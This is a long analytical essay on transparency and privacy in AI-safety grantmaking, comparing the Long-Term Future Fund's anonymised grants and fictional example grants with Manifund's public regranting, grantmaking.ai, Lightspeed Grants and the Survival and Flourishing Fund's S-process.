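Harris and Neely (2021), in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*, studied more than 14,000 non-profits. They estimated which kinds of organisation were likely to be transparent, then controlled for that likelihood when comparing later contributions. More transparent organisations received more contributions, and the increase was larger for those with better performance to report. A fund that expects most of its grants to achieve little might therefore gain less from publishing outcomes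 than a charity with steady results.

Candid's researchers repeated the analysis with newer data in *Do Nonprofits With a Candid Seal of Transparency Raise More Funds?* (Clerkin, Hollander and colleagues, 2025). They compared 148,786 charities, 23% of which held a seal from 2021 or 2022, and adjusted for factors including assets, fundraising costs, governance and the likelihood of seeking a seal. Charities with a seal received 62% more in contributions in 2023 than similar charities without one, compared with 53% in the earlier study. The difference was 61% among charities with less than $1 million in revenue or expenses.

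It is very unlikely that the seals caused all of this. The analysis did not adjust for how much each charity had raised the year before, and charities with the highest seal already averaged $5.8 million in contributions in 2022, compared with about $2 million for charities that had not claimed their profiles. Charities that depend on donations are also more likely to seek a seal, and they may work harder at fundraising in ways that tax returns don't show. A seal also lets a charity accept donations through Apple Pay, which could increase its income even if no donor reads the profile. Sato (2025), writing for Candid in *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits—by 62%*, presents the result as an effect of transparency, but Clerkin and colleagues conclude only that there is a strong association.

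A separate analysis of more than a million yearly records, from 2014 to 2018, found a much smaller difference of about 7% for having any seal. For the highest seal, the difference was 34% compared with no rating. Donors didn't penalise poor performers that held ratings, so many donors may have been responding to the badge rather than the information behind it. The lowest seal takes about 15 minutes to earn and requires little more than a charity's name, mission and address, which is very different from naming every grantee.

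Charity Navigator, another US organisation, gives charities up to four stars. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2025) compares charities on either side of a threshold and finds that moving from three stars to four raises contributions by 6%. Charities also adjust their behaviour to get just above the thresholds, partly by misreporting their administrative costs. Earlier work on the same ratings found little effect overall but a substantial one for small, little-known charities, which are more like the LTFF.

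Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though they usually involve small sums. Schmelzer, Stott and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of disaggregated financial statements on potential nonprofit donors*, found that breaking down financial information in more detail increased both trust and donations. This is the closest parallel to listing grants one by one, but spending can be broken down without naming anyone, so the finding supports publishing purposes and amounts more than publishing names.

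*Quality certifications for nonprofits, charitable giving, and donor's trust* (Adena, Alizade and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 486 students in the Berlin area read a letter from a local charity that helps families of children and young adults with life-threatening conditions. About half, chosen at random, read a version that also explained that the charity held an independent German quality certificate. The students knew they had a 5% chance of winning €17, and each decided in advance how much of it to donate if they won. Those who read about the certificate chose to give about 10% more and reported more trust in the charity.

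The students never saw the charity's accounts, so an outside verdict can apparently reassure donors without giving them the details. A jury's published votes might do the same for anonymous grants, although a certificate for a children's charity is much easier to understand than a verdict on AI safety research. Adena and colleagues then told the other students about the certificate and let everyone revise their decision. Most kept their original amount, and the gap between the groups remained. The researchers concluded that certification is less likely to affect existing donors, which suggests a new safeguard at the LTFF would have done more to attract new donors than to change the minds of people who already gave.

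## 2023 to 2024: Selected writeups, anonymised entries and invented examples

The LTFF didn't adopt the safeguards donors had proposed, but it began to explain its decisions more. From August 2023, its managers published several posts about how they chose between applications. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024, covered another eleven months of grants. The people described in these documents included real grantees who weren't named and applicants the managers had invented.

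### Who went unnamed in the 2024 report

The fund paid out 141 grants worth $5,363,105 in this period, and recommended $6,290,550. Twenty-five grantees asked for anonymised entries, and 13 asked not to appear in the report.

| | Grants | Share of grants paid | Stated amount | Share of money paid | Share of money recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised | 25 | 18% | $790,251 | 15% | 13% |
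| Unreported | 13 | 9% | $529,819 | 10% | 8% |
| Together | 38 | 27% | $1,320,070 | 25% | 21% |

Both kinds of grant had become less common. In the previous report, by Bergal and colleagues, they made up more than a third of all grants, and the unreported ones alone accounted for 11% of the money.

The money for anonymous grants may have fallen less than the table suggests. The version that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues posted online for discussion lists the public grants individually. Its 25 anonymous entries add up to $1,008,613, which is $218,362 more than the stated total. The list may show what the managers recommended instead of what the fund paid. It also includes some grants from April 2024, after the period ended, but leaving those out doesn't remove the difference. With the higher figure, about 24% of the recommended money was for unnamed recipients.

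Fifteen of the 25 anonymous grants were for less than $30,000, but three grants of more than $100,000 made up just over half of the money. The largest public grant of the period, $275,000, went to an unnamed recipient, and the fund explained it in one line.

### What the seven writeups disclose

Seven grants, worth $360,085 or about 6% of the money recommended, received a full writeup. That was half the share in the previous report. In 2019, each grant's strongest supporter usually wrote the explanation. This time Zhang wrote all seven, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed his text. A writer who isn't a grant's main supporter has less reason to leave out the people who doubted it, and Zhang included several.

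Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a non-profit that maintains websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety, received $99,330. About two-thirds was for 1.25 full-time-equivalent staff for a year. The primary investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who examined it in detail doubted it met the fund's standard. Habryka was excited about it, although none of AED's roughly 15 projects particularly impressed him on its own. He had heard of many people AED had helped, and he thought good infrastructure work often consists of scattered support that is hard to document. Other managers worried that AED was attempting too many things at once, and that newcomers who discovered AI safety through its websites might think less of the field.

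The managers voted, and the grant passed. Zhang explained that the fund tended to say yes when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The managers thought a grant that one of them strongly favoured was more likely to be a rare big success than one they all mildly liked.

The Long-Term Future Fund still decided by average score, on its scale from −5 to +5. According to its August 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a grant then needed an average above 2.9. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, so a grant could pass with two of its three scores below the threshold.

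Donors could therefore see a real disagreement, the arguments on each side and the rule of thumb behind the decision, which is more than most of the 2019 writeups offered. They still couldn't see the scores or who the doubters were. The writeup also has no statement about conflicts of interest, an omission that matters more to donors when a single manager's enthusiasm can decide a grant.

Three of the seven writeups report outcomes. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical project in AI safety. He wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on tasks its trainers cannot check. He published a paper and a set of tests, and found that it often won't, even when it is probably capable of answering correctly. The managers had liked the project because it was cheap, feasible and aimed at an obvious difficulty. Donors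 can compare those reasons with a finished paper, which was rarely possible for other LTFF grants.

Another grant provided $40,000 to turn existing research on steering language models into a conference publication. By June 2024 the researchers had put two papers online, but Zhang believed no conference or journal had formally published either yet. Readers could see that the grant had not yet achieved its stated purpose.

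Zhang also published an objection to one of his claims of success. He had praised some independent researchers the fund supported for their work on finding readable patterns inside language models. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed and thought similar work at the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang was not convinced, but admitted he lacked the expertise to judge.

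### Choosing which grants to explain

Zhang picked the seven grants because they seemed interesting and covered much of the fund's range. He warned in a footnote that they were probably unlike the average grant, and certainly unlike marginal grants, which the fund would have dropped if it had slightly less money.

Donors can't tell from this warning how far to discount what they read. Zhang would have had about 28 successes to choose from if one in five of the 141 grants had gone well, and seven if only one in 20 had. Seven was enough to fill the report, so readers could have seen the same writeups in either case.

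Seven randomly chosen grants would have been more informative. If one in five grants succeeded, a sample of seven would include at least one success about 79% of the time, whereas if one in 20 succeeded, it would usually include none. Seven grants are too few for a good estimate of the success rate, but the evidence would build up if the fund drew a new sample for every report.

The fund could also have explained its largest grants, as Bergal had planned to do in 2022. Nine of the public grants were for $100,000 or more, totalling about $1.46 million, and only one of them has a writeup. Explaining all nine would have taken two more writeups than Zhang produced and covered four times as much money. Three of the nine went to anonymous recipients, so those writeups would have needed more care.

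The report came out more than a year after some of the grants, so Zhang could include results. But he also already knew how some projects had turned out when he described the managers' reasons, and people tend to remember the reasons that later looked good. The original evaluations are not public, so donors can't compare them with his summaries.

### The $17,000 biosecurity grant

One of the seven writeups describes an anonymous grantee who received $17,000 for independent research on the security of new biotechnology. The work involved outlining vulnerabilities, proposing solutions and persuading the relevant people to adopt them. The grantee had applied for a year's stipend, but found outside funding for most of that time while the LTFF was deciding, and then asked only for the difference.

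Zhang, the primary evaluator, thought the work quite valuable but had to rely on advisers more than he would have liked. He asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked that person's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both liked the approach and thought it suited the applicant. They also noticed the applicant's unusually strong "security mindset", the habit of thinking about how someone could attack or misuse a system. Zhang liked that the grantee could work discreetly, whereas academics are under pressure to publish. He thought that, on some reasonable assumptions, this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three.

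He also saw significant risks even if the grantee did the work well, presumably because an account of vulnerabilities can help an attacker. He had again deferred to his advisers on whether to go ahead.

Zhang and the grantee had agreed not to share every detail. He didn't name the grantee, the advisers, the other funder or the technologies involved, and he didn't explain why the grantee wanted anonymity. He also didn't say whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest. When the fund made its first anonymous grant in 2020, it named its outside reviewer and reported that no manager had a conflict.

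Donors can't judge the expertise or independence of advisers they can't identify, so two unnamed advisers may reassure them less than one well-known researcher. But in a field this small, naming an adviser might help readers identify the grantee. The other funder's decision is some further evidence that the project was sound, though donors don't know who that funder was either. The writeup seems to balance transparency and anonymity reasonably well for a $17,000 top-up, but none of the other 24 anonymous grants has a comparable writeup.

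### Zhang's change of view

Zhang added that he didn't "love giving anonymous grants" and had moved slightly against them over the past year. He thought the fund had originally meant them for people with sensitive personal concerns and, less often, for confidential research on dangerous information, but that this purpose had "been somewhat eroded". He suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. He found this understandable for each grantee but thought it made it harder for the community to stay well informed.

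Zhang stressed that this was his personal view. One fund manager who saw an earlier draft disagreed, but Zhang did not publish the manager's name or reasons.

Zhang described a common problem in which each grantee who opts out avoids a small nuisance and everyone who reads the list loses a little. But he couldn't show how large the problem was. Applicants had not needed to give a reason for opting out since 2021, so the fund had no systematic way to count the trivial requests. The anonymised entries don't settle this either, because most are for ordinary stipends, study or research costs, and people with very sensitive reasons for privacy may also do ordinary work.

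Zhang hoped his writeup would make "the ~10% of our grants that are anonymous" less opaque to donors. According to the report, 18% of the grants were anonymised. His figure is closer to the share of unreported grants, for which the report gives only the number and total value.

### How a few details can identify someone

An anonymised entry in the report gives the month, the exact amount and the purpose. The managers usually took the purpose from the applicant's short description, with occasional changes. Applicants write that description to explain a project to the fund, perhaps before thinking about who else will read it.

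Suppose a fund publishes this entry: "Anonymous, $31,850, March 2024. Six months' research on how insurers could price the theft of AI models, including three weeks in Singapore." Perhaps 800 people work in the field or are trying to enter it, and twenty of them have written or spoken about insurance. Public online profiles show that three of those twenty left a job around March, and only one of the three posted photographs from Singapore. A reader can therefore identify her by combining the details, even though each one fits several people.

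The amount means little to a stranger, but a former colleague who once commented on her draft budget would recognise $31,850. When she publishes a paper in October on insuring AI models, its title will nearly match the entry's description. Anyone who notices the match will learn what she was paid and that she didn't want people to know.

The fund could protect her by making the entry vaguer, but readers would learn less from it. The numbers below are part of the same invented case.

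| Published entry | People it could describe | What readers lose, besides the name |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, $31,850, six months on insurers and the theft of AI models, with three weeks in Singapore | 1 | Nothing |
| First half of 2024, about $30,000, research on AI and insurance | 8 | The exact cost and the details of the plan |
| 2024, $25,000 to $50,000, research on AI governance | 150 | The topic |
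| 2024, one of 14 private research grants worth $600,000 in total | 800 | The size and purpose of each grant |

Rounding the amount and leaving out Singapore withholds very little from readers, though a close acquaintance might still guess which of eight candidates received the grant. Removing the topic protects the grantee much better, but a donor who thinks insurance is irrelevant to AI safety would then not know to object.

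A fund doesn't have to use the same level of disclosure for everyone. It could ask grantees who want anonymity to rewrite their own entries before publication, since they know best which details their acquaintances would recognise. The managers would then only need to check that the new versions were accurate and not needlessly vague.

### Invented grants near the line

Rejected applicants have a stronger claim to privacy than grantees, because they have received nothing in return for publicity. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) includes an answer on why managers might avoid criticising particular applications. Criticism could look like "punching down", and it would make applying riskier than applicants had reason to expect. But donors wanted to know which projects the fund was turning away, so the managers described fictional ones.

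They published the first set in August 2023, when the fund was short of money. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. He then grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them on the list. He and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended these into fictional grants.

The post grouped the results by budget. With $100,000 for six months, the fund might pay $55,000 for a year of research by a highly recommended computer scientist. With $1 million, it might also pay $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety. With $5 million, its target, it might add $15,000 for translating a series of blog posts into Spanish, or $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher. The post also listed what the fund might add with $10 million.

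Donors can't get this information from lists of past grants, because an extra donation funds whatever comes next in the ranking, which is usually worse than the average grant. The LTFF had roughly $1 million, counting its reserves and firm promises, so a new donor was paying for something like the translation or the graduate's research. Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 donated, so a $10,000 gift moved the fund $30,000 further down its list. The post included a request that people not donate if they thought their money would do more good elsewhere.

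In November 2023, the fund's managers published another set of fictional cases, this time based on applications they had narrowly rejected. By June 2024, the fund had lowered its standard as donations rose. Zhang and colleagues then told donors to read the same cases as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more cases, ranging from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. The fund said it had narrowly accepted or rejected each one, but didn't say which it had accepted. One reader really wanted to know, and asked whether the rejected applicants would have passed if they had requested 10 to 25% less. Donors don't need the verdicts much, because a project just above the funding line is about as good as one just below it. The verdicts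 would be more useful to an applicant deciding whether to leave a job.

### Why outsiders can't check the examples

No real application corresponds to a blended one, and rejected applications don't appear in the grants database. The scores are private too, so readers can't confirm that the managers ranked the applications as described or chose them at random. Once the fund had spent the money, donors could compare its actual grants with the examples, but they could judge only whether the two seemed broadly similar.

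Blending applications can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. One applicant might have an excellent record and a vague plan, and another a weak record and a precise plan. A fictional applicant with the excellent record and the precise plan would be better than either, so donors would overestimate the quality of the projects the fund was turning away. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that its August post included little about how well each applicant suited the project, although fit strongly affected real decisions. The managers were also trying to raise money, which gave them a reason to make the unfunded projects look attractive.

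One reader suggested giving larger grants a greater chance of being sampled, because donors care about what each dollar buys. By this reader's figures, 5% of LTFF grants were for about $2,000 or less and 5% were for about $169,000 or more. If every grant had an equal chance, a small sample could easily consist mostly of cheap projects that account for little of the money.

A trusted outsider could have compared the fictional cases with the real applications in confidence and reported whether they were fair, but the fund doesn't seem to have arranged this. Many readers liked the August post anyway, including two who found it persuasive even though they had no way to verify its account. One had been sad to hear that EA Funds would no longer share all its grants publicly, but thought the post went a long way towards making up for it and became much more likely to recommend the fund. The other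 had been considering giving elsewhere because they knew too little about the fund's process, and now expected to keep donating.

Invented examples also don't help donors find projects to fund. In the September 2023 session, a reader asked the LTFF to publish a database of real applications it would have funded with more money, preferably with their scores. The reply instead gave a fictional example, a series of AI safety events in New York. The reader explained that they had meant real projects, which donors could fund directly, and that a public endorsement from the LTFF would have been a strong signal. The LTFF could have let applicants who narrowly missed out choose whether to be listed, and some would probably have accepted the publicity for another chance at funding.

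## 2023 to 2026: Funders that publish applications and reasons

The LTFF wrote fictional applications partly to protect the people it had turned down. Manifund, the funding platform that runs Trace, instead put real applications online before anyone had decided whether to fund them. Its main programme relies on regrantors, who each receive a budget and choose grants themselves. The programme launched in 2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000.

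### From proposal to payment

An applicant creates a public page describing the project and the money it needs, and anyone can comment on it. A regrantor who wants to support the project can offer part of their budget without a committee vote, and writes an explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, then credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, where they can withdraw it. Regrantors can also look for projects themselves. Manifund expected most grants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the applicant and to take less than two weeks from there.

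Manifund grantees report back afterwards. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reviews some early grants, including $7,200 from the regrantor Joel Becker for five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker explained that Long had a modest, well-prepared request for AI companies but wasn't sure whether to make it, which Becker found "preposterous". In his final report, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Readers could see why the grant was made and what came of it, which was rarely possible at the LTFF. They also learned that Long had been hesitating and would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs, which is the kind of information some LTFF applicants wanted to keep private.

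Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's explanation, even for a $600 grant to a student to present a poster. It doesn't require donors to be named. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million of the first round's money and nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, who together controlled most of the money.

### The Timaeus grant

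Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, was just starting when it posted its first proposal in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic and former temporary LTFF manager, funded and endorsed it. Two more regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, then added money because of his grant and endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. Marcus Abramovitch also contributed, and the total came to $143,000. Manifund thinks the public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably also helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

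Publicity was very valuable for Timaeus because one respected researcher's opinion brought in money from several sources. But a donor shouldn't count the four regrantors as independent judges, because if Hubinger had been wrong about Timaeus, at least two of the others would probably have repeated his mistake.

Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and Coefficient Giving made a $160 million grant to the combined organisation, the funder's largest ever in AI safety. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats the early donors as investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the later grant, or $32 million, about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, the $143,000 would now be "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

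The calculation depends heavily on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit. Below about 14%, the grant no longer covers the whole budget. The calculation also counts money raised from another funder as success, although the $160 million has not yet produced the research it is meant to fund. Still, the regrantors were early supporters of something that a much larger funder later wanted, and they published their reasons long before the result, unlike the LTFF in its 2024 writeups.

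Manifund chose this example because it succeeded. Staff asked an AI tool to rank all the past regrants, then described six of its top eight in a fundraising post. The other grants are also public, so a sceptical donor can go through them. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed grants that Manifund staff thought were great and others that "weren't such good fits", and described his opinions as low-confidence. Such reviews are useful to donors, but a grantee who agreed to a public application may not have expected Manifund's staff to judge the grant publicly.

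### What the regrantors write

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400, just over a third of the LTFF's average. From April 2025 to June 2026, the regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million, roughly half of them for $5,000 or less.

The eight largest projects of that period, a convenient but not random sample, received $1.1 million. Regrantors made 25 decisions to fund them, counting each regrantor once per project, and Manifund shows a reason for 19 of those decisions. Those 19 account for about 94% of the money. The largest contribution shown without a reason is $30,000.

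The data page prints only about the first 40 words of each reason, which cuts off 17 of the 19. The remaining two, at 26 and 36 words, each accompanied a $100,000 grant. One regrantor thought hands-on experiments were probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that the grantee did them well. The other said that the grantee's work had strongly influenced his own research. Both regrantors are respected researchers, so their approval is some evidence that the grants were good, but a donor who doesn't know them learns no more from these reasons than from the shortest LTFF writeups of 2019.

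None of the 19 openings expresses a doubt about the grantee's ability. Marius Hobbhahn came closest to a reservation when he gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and noted that this wasn't the kind of project he had wanted to spend his budget on. Regrantors were more open about where their opinions came from. Becker wrote that his view of a group he gave $150,000 was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", and named one. Two of Lightcone's other supporters mentioned possible conflicts of interest in their opening lines. People tend to begin with praise, so some of the longer reasons may contain doubts further down.

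Kidd stated a doubt in a comment on another Manifund project, an attempt to measure the impact of AI safety organisations. He suspected that the work would be "quite hard" and might need more money. He also listed his positions at several organisations in the field, and said he had funded only part of the project to leave room for other donors and reduce his conflict of interest. He added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. He disclosed his conflicts much more fully than the LTFF did for most of its grants. His doubt, however, was about the difficulty of the task, and he credited the applicant with relevant experience.

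Regrantors have good reasons to avoid criticising people. Those named in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* include senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who may later hire their grantees or work with them. A regrantor with serious doubts can simply not fund the project, and then has nothing to explain. Zhang quoted dissenting colleagues at the LTFF, but a regrantor who decides alone has none to quote, so any dissent has to come from commenters, who mostly work in the same small field.

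In 2025 Manifund claimed to provide more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. This is believable if the applications count, since the LTFF was publishing one line about most of its grants. But applicants wrote much of the detail on Manifund in order to get funded.

### Working in public

Manifund co-founder Austin Chen said at the launch that ideally almost no information would be private, except perhaps things like instructions for building bombs. He thought this attitude had been very good for his earlier company, the prediction market Manifold. A commenter on the launch post suggested that some details, such as a grantee's medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen wasn't very worried, because Manifund was one small funder among several, but he put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30%. The policy was still in place in January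 2026.

Another commenter pointed out that publishing applications exposes people with unusual names more than others. An employer who searches for John Smith will hardly ever find his grant application, whereas someone with a nearly unique name can expect theirs to turn up. Applicants with unusual names therefore have more reason not to apply, regardless of the quality of their projects. The commenter noted that Manifund could make the pages harder to find through name searches while keeping them open to the community.

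Regrantors also face public criticism. Under the same post, an anonymous commenter wrote that one regrantor's only qualification seemed to be her relationship with a founder. Chen replied that he and the regrantor had $50,000 budgets mainly to test the site as its users would, and that the main donor had known this in advance. The regrantor agreed that it looked bad and said she would not have been hired as a grantmaker elsewhere. She added that writing public explanations had led her to improve the questions the site asks regrantors. Donors got a useful answer about a conflict of interest, but several people thought the criticism was unnecessarily harsh, and one called it incredibly hurtful.

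A week after the launch, Manifund also credited its public proposals with reaching the top of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and bringing in seven new small donors. Some donors plan to use the public record to choose regrantors, as intended. Lajara expected to pick one every three or four months based on their recent grants and track records, which would be impossible at a fund that reports only the committee's decisions.

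Manifund made an exception to its usual transparency for one of its own staff in 2026. Caroline Ellison, a former executive at FTX's sister company who had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud, worked there for two months under the pseudonym Carol. Chen and Carol (2026) explained in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she hadn't wanted a public announcement during a work trial, when she might be let go a month later. Chen apologised for compromising on transparency but still endorsed the decision. An applicant who doesn't want a failed proposal on record could give much the same reason for anonymity, but would have to apply to a different funder.

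According to the same announcement, Ellison built a tool that found several misregistered transactions in Manifund's database, involving five- or six-figure sums. Manifund publishes its code, its finances and the underlying data, but a public list of grants can still contain large errors until somebody checks it against the payments.

### Grants that can't be public

Manifund recommends that people whose grants are unsuited to publication go to other funders, and has named the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Manifund can be completely open about its grants partly because those funders were willing to be less open. Its recommendation became less useful in August 2026, when the LTFF closed.

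Manifund's pages don't show how many good applicants it loses because they won't apply in public. The LTFF knew about such people only because several told Bergal that its reports had put them off. More than a quarter of the grants in the LTFF's 2024 report were anonymous or unreported, which gives a rough idea of the demand for privacy when grantees have a choice. Some of those grantees would presumably have accepted publicity if they had no other way to get the money. A funder that offers private grants could find out more by asking applicants whether they had considered Manifund and why they decided against it.

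### The grantmaking.ai round

In June 2026 a new platform, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million for projects that reduce the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI. Its founders expected billions of dollars in new funding for AI safety. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argued that the field lacked the people and systems to spend it well, especially on small projects. The founders wanted to build a public database of projects seeking money, with references and endorsements.

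Matt Brooks, the platform's lead developer, wrote in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) that grants would range from $5,000 to $50,000. Applications were mostly public, but applicants could keep some sensitive details private. Anyone could comment, and the best commenters would share $100,000 to give to projects. If the organisers spent the other $900,000 on grants, they could make between 18 and 180. Three Manifund regrantors, Abramovitch, Kidd and Gavin Leech, reviewed the applications. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page set 28 July as the date for final decisions and required grantees to post quarterly public updates.

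The updates may be the most useful part. They would cover failures as well as successes, so readers wouldn't have to rely on a funder's choice of highlights. But four reports a year, even brief ones, are a lot to ask of someone with a $5,000 grant.

The reviewers could write private comments, which other funders could ask to see. Reviewers could use these comments to express doubts about people they might meet again, but as a result the public could read an applicant's whole case and only part of the reviewers' response.

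On 5 August, Manifund's grantmaking.ai account showed $239,650 in pending offers and another $202,550 available. The offers included $30,000 for using hardware sensors to classify computing workloads, $19,650 for a public monitor of China's AI registry and $15,000 for translating mathematical AI safety research into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. These balances don't show how much the round had already paid out. As of December 2026, grantmaking.ai does not appear to have published a total for applications or grants, or a collected set of the reviewers' reasons, so future applicants can't easily estimate their chances.

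### Who bears the cost

Writing the public text takes managers' time, but grantees bear most of the risk, because a manager may publish doubts that the grantee would rather keep private. Applicants who write it themselves can leave out anything embarrassing, but they may then not tell the funder about a health problem or a plan to leave a job, even if it matters to the decision. They also can't provide an outsider's honest view of the project's weaknesses, which is what donors most need to judge a regrantor.

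Publishing applications saves fund managers time but may not save time overall. If each writeup took two hours, the LTFF's managers would have needed 526 hours to write up the 263 grants the fund made in the year to March 2023. If the fund had instead published all 878 applications, and each applicant had spent one extra hour making theirs suitable for the public, the applicants would have spent 878 hours. Applicants who received no grant would have spent about 70% of those hours.

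Those people would also have been visible, which the LTFF's managers had tried to avoid. On a public platform, strangers can read and criticise a proposal before anyone has decided to fund it. If it isn't funded, readers can't tell whether the regrantors thought the project was bad, had spent their budgets or never looked at it, and may well assume the worst.

In return, a rejected applicant gets a chance that another donor will find the page. A reader had wanted roughly this when they asked the LTFF for a list of real projects it couldn't afford. The chance seems small. The eight largest projects in Manifund's 2025 cycle raised about $124,000 on the site from donors other than regrantors, and $103,000 of that went to Lightcone, which was already well known. Five of the eight raised nothing from these donors. All eight had at least one regrantor's support, so a project without any would probably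 do worse, although some donors may read a proposal on the site and pay the applicant directly. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* describes a more private arrangement, in which only the funders, evaluators and other grantmakers on its platform can see applications by default.

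## 2023 to 2026: Funders that share reasoning with donors and not the public

Oliver Habryka, who had written most of the LTFF's long explanations in 2019, tried a different way of informing donors in June 2023, when his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightspeed Grants. The round had a budget of $5 million, mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Habryka argued that donors to funds like the LTFF had little insight into the funds' grants, especially now that the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund were publishing fewer writeups. Lightspeed let funders read the applications themselves, then follow evaluators they trusted, bring in their own, or choose projects directly.

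The round drew about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. Lightcone's staff, the evaluators and the funders could read them, and any of these people might publish their evaluations. Applicants could put confidential information in a separate field of the form, which the funders could read but the public could not.

### How the S-process divides the money

Lightspeed used a version of the S-process, the method used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn mostly funds. According to SFF (2023), the S stands for "simulation" because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating the money before they decide.

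Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding, and these estimates normally fall as an applicant gets more money. Funders rate the evaluators in a similar way, by how much money they would trust each one to direct. An algorithm then spends each evaluator's share on whichever applicant that evaluator values most at that point. If two evaluators want to fund the same applicant, they split the cost.

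Suppose a foundation has $300,000 to give and a programmer has $100,000. Two evaluators, Carla and Dev, read applications from a research lab, a course for students and a newsletter. Carla would give the lab up to $120,000 and then the course up to $120,000. Dev would give the lab up to $80,000 and then the newsletter up to $160,000. The foundation lets Carla direct $200,000 and Dev $100,000, while the programmer lets Dev direct all $100,000. Each evaluator therefore directs $200,000.

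Without coordination, Carla would give the lab $120,000 and Dev $80,000, which in total is $80,000 more than either thought it could use well. Instead, they split the lab's first $80,000 equally, and Carla alone pays the next $40,000. Each saves $40,000, which goes to the next project in their order. The lab and the course end up with $120,000 each and the newsletter with $160,000. The foundation pays $100,000 of the lab's grant, all of the course's and half of the newsletter's, and the programmer pays the rest.

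Habryka's newer platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same approach. The table applies the default settings described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) to the example.

| Step | What the funders and evaluators see | What the lab sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three projects apply | All three applications | Its own application | Nothing |
| Carla and Dev rank the projects | Both rankings and most of the reasons | Nothing | Nothing |
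| The funders choose how far to trust each evaluator | How everyone would split the bills | Nothing | Nothing |
| The funders commit their money | The final grants | Its own $120,000 | Whatever a funder or evaluator publishes |

The programmer can find out why Dev likes the newsletter so much and switch to Carla if the reasons seem weak, but the lab never learns that Dev thought $80,000 was enough for it.

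### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations to Tallinn. Each entry gives the organisation or researcher, the charity or company that would receive the money, and the amount. The amounts add up to the $34.33 million that SFF reports for the whole round, so the list appears complete, unlike the LTFF's lists after that fund began leaving out unreported grants.

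SFF publishes no reasons for individual grants. Every entry lists the purpose as general support, sometimes with a project's name. A reader can see that SFF recommended $1.5 million for a biosecurity project, but not what the evaluators hoped it would do or what worried them about it.

SFF does disclose some disagreement among its evaluators. It marks a recommendation with one asterisk when an evaluator wants to oppose it publicly, and with two when more than one does. Two of the 88 entries are marked, and one of them, for $667,000, has two asterisks. The asterisks don't show who objected or why. By contrast, in 2024 Zhang explained the LTFF managers' doubts about a $99,330 grant in several paragraphs.

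Outsiders can also compare quick decisions with slower ones. Before each round, people with their own budgets give applicants some early money through "speculation grants". In seven cases, the evaluators later recommended less than the speculation grant, by a total of about $590,000. Public records of a later evaluation being less generous than the first are rare. The early grants may not have been mistakes, since some of the organisations may have raised money elsewhere in the meantime.

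SFF named the nine of its 12 evaluators who agreed to be named. Six evaluators were on the Main Track, and two smaller tracks, one for work on freedom and one for work on fairness, had three each. SFF publishes how much each track recommended for each organisation, which lets outsiders partly check for conflicts of interest. For example, Nate Soares, a Main Track evaluator, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation for which the round recommended $1,607,000. The Freedom Track, which he wasn't on, recommended all but $46,000 of that.

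The same check doesn't work for the Freedom Track because one of its three evaluators is anonymous. That track recommended $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million before the round. SFF's rules for its 2021 round let evaluators with a conflict of interest answer questions about an applicant but not recommend money for it. Outsiders have to trust that anonymous evaluators follow such rules, just as LTFF donors had to trust that conflict rules were followed when a grantee was anonymous.

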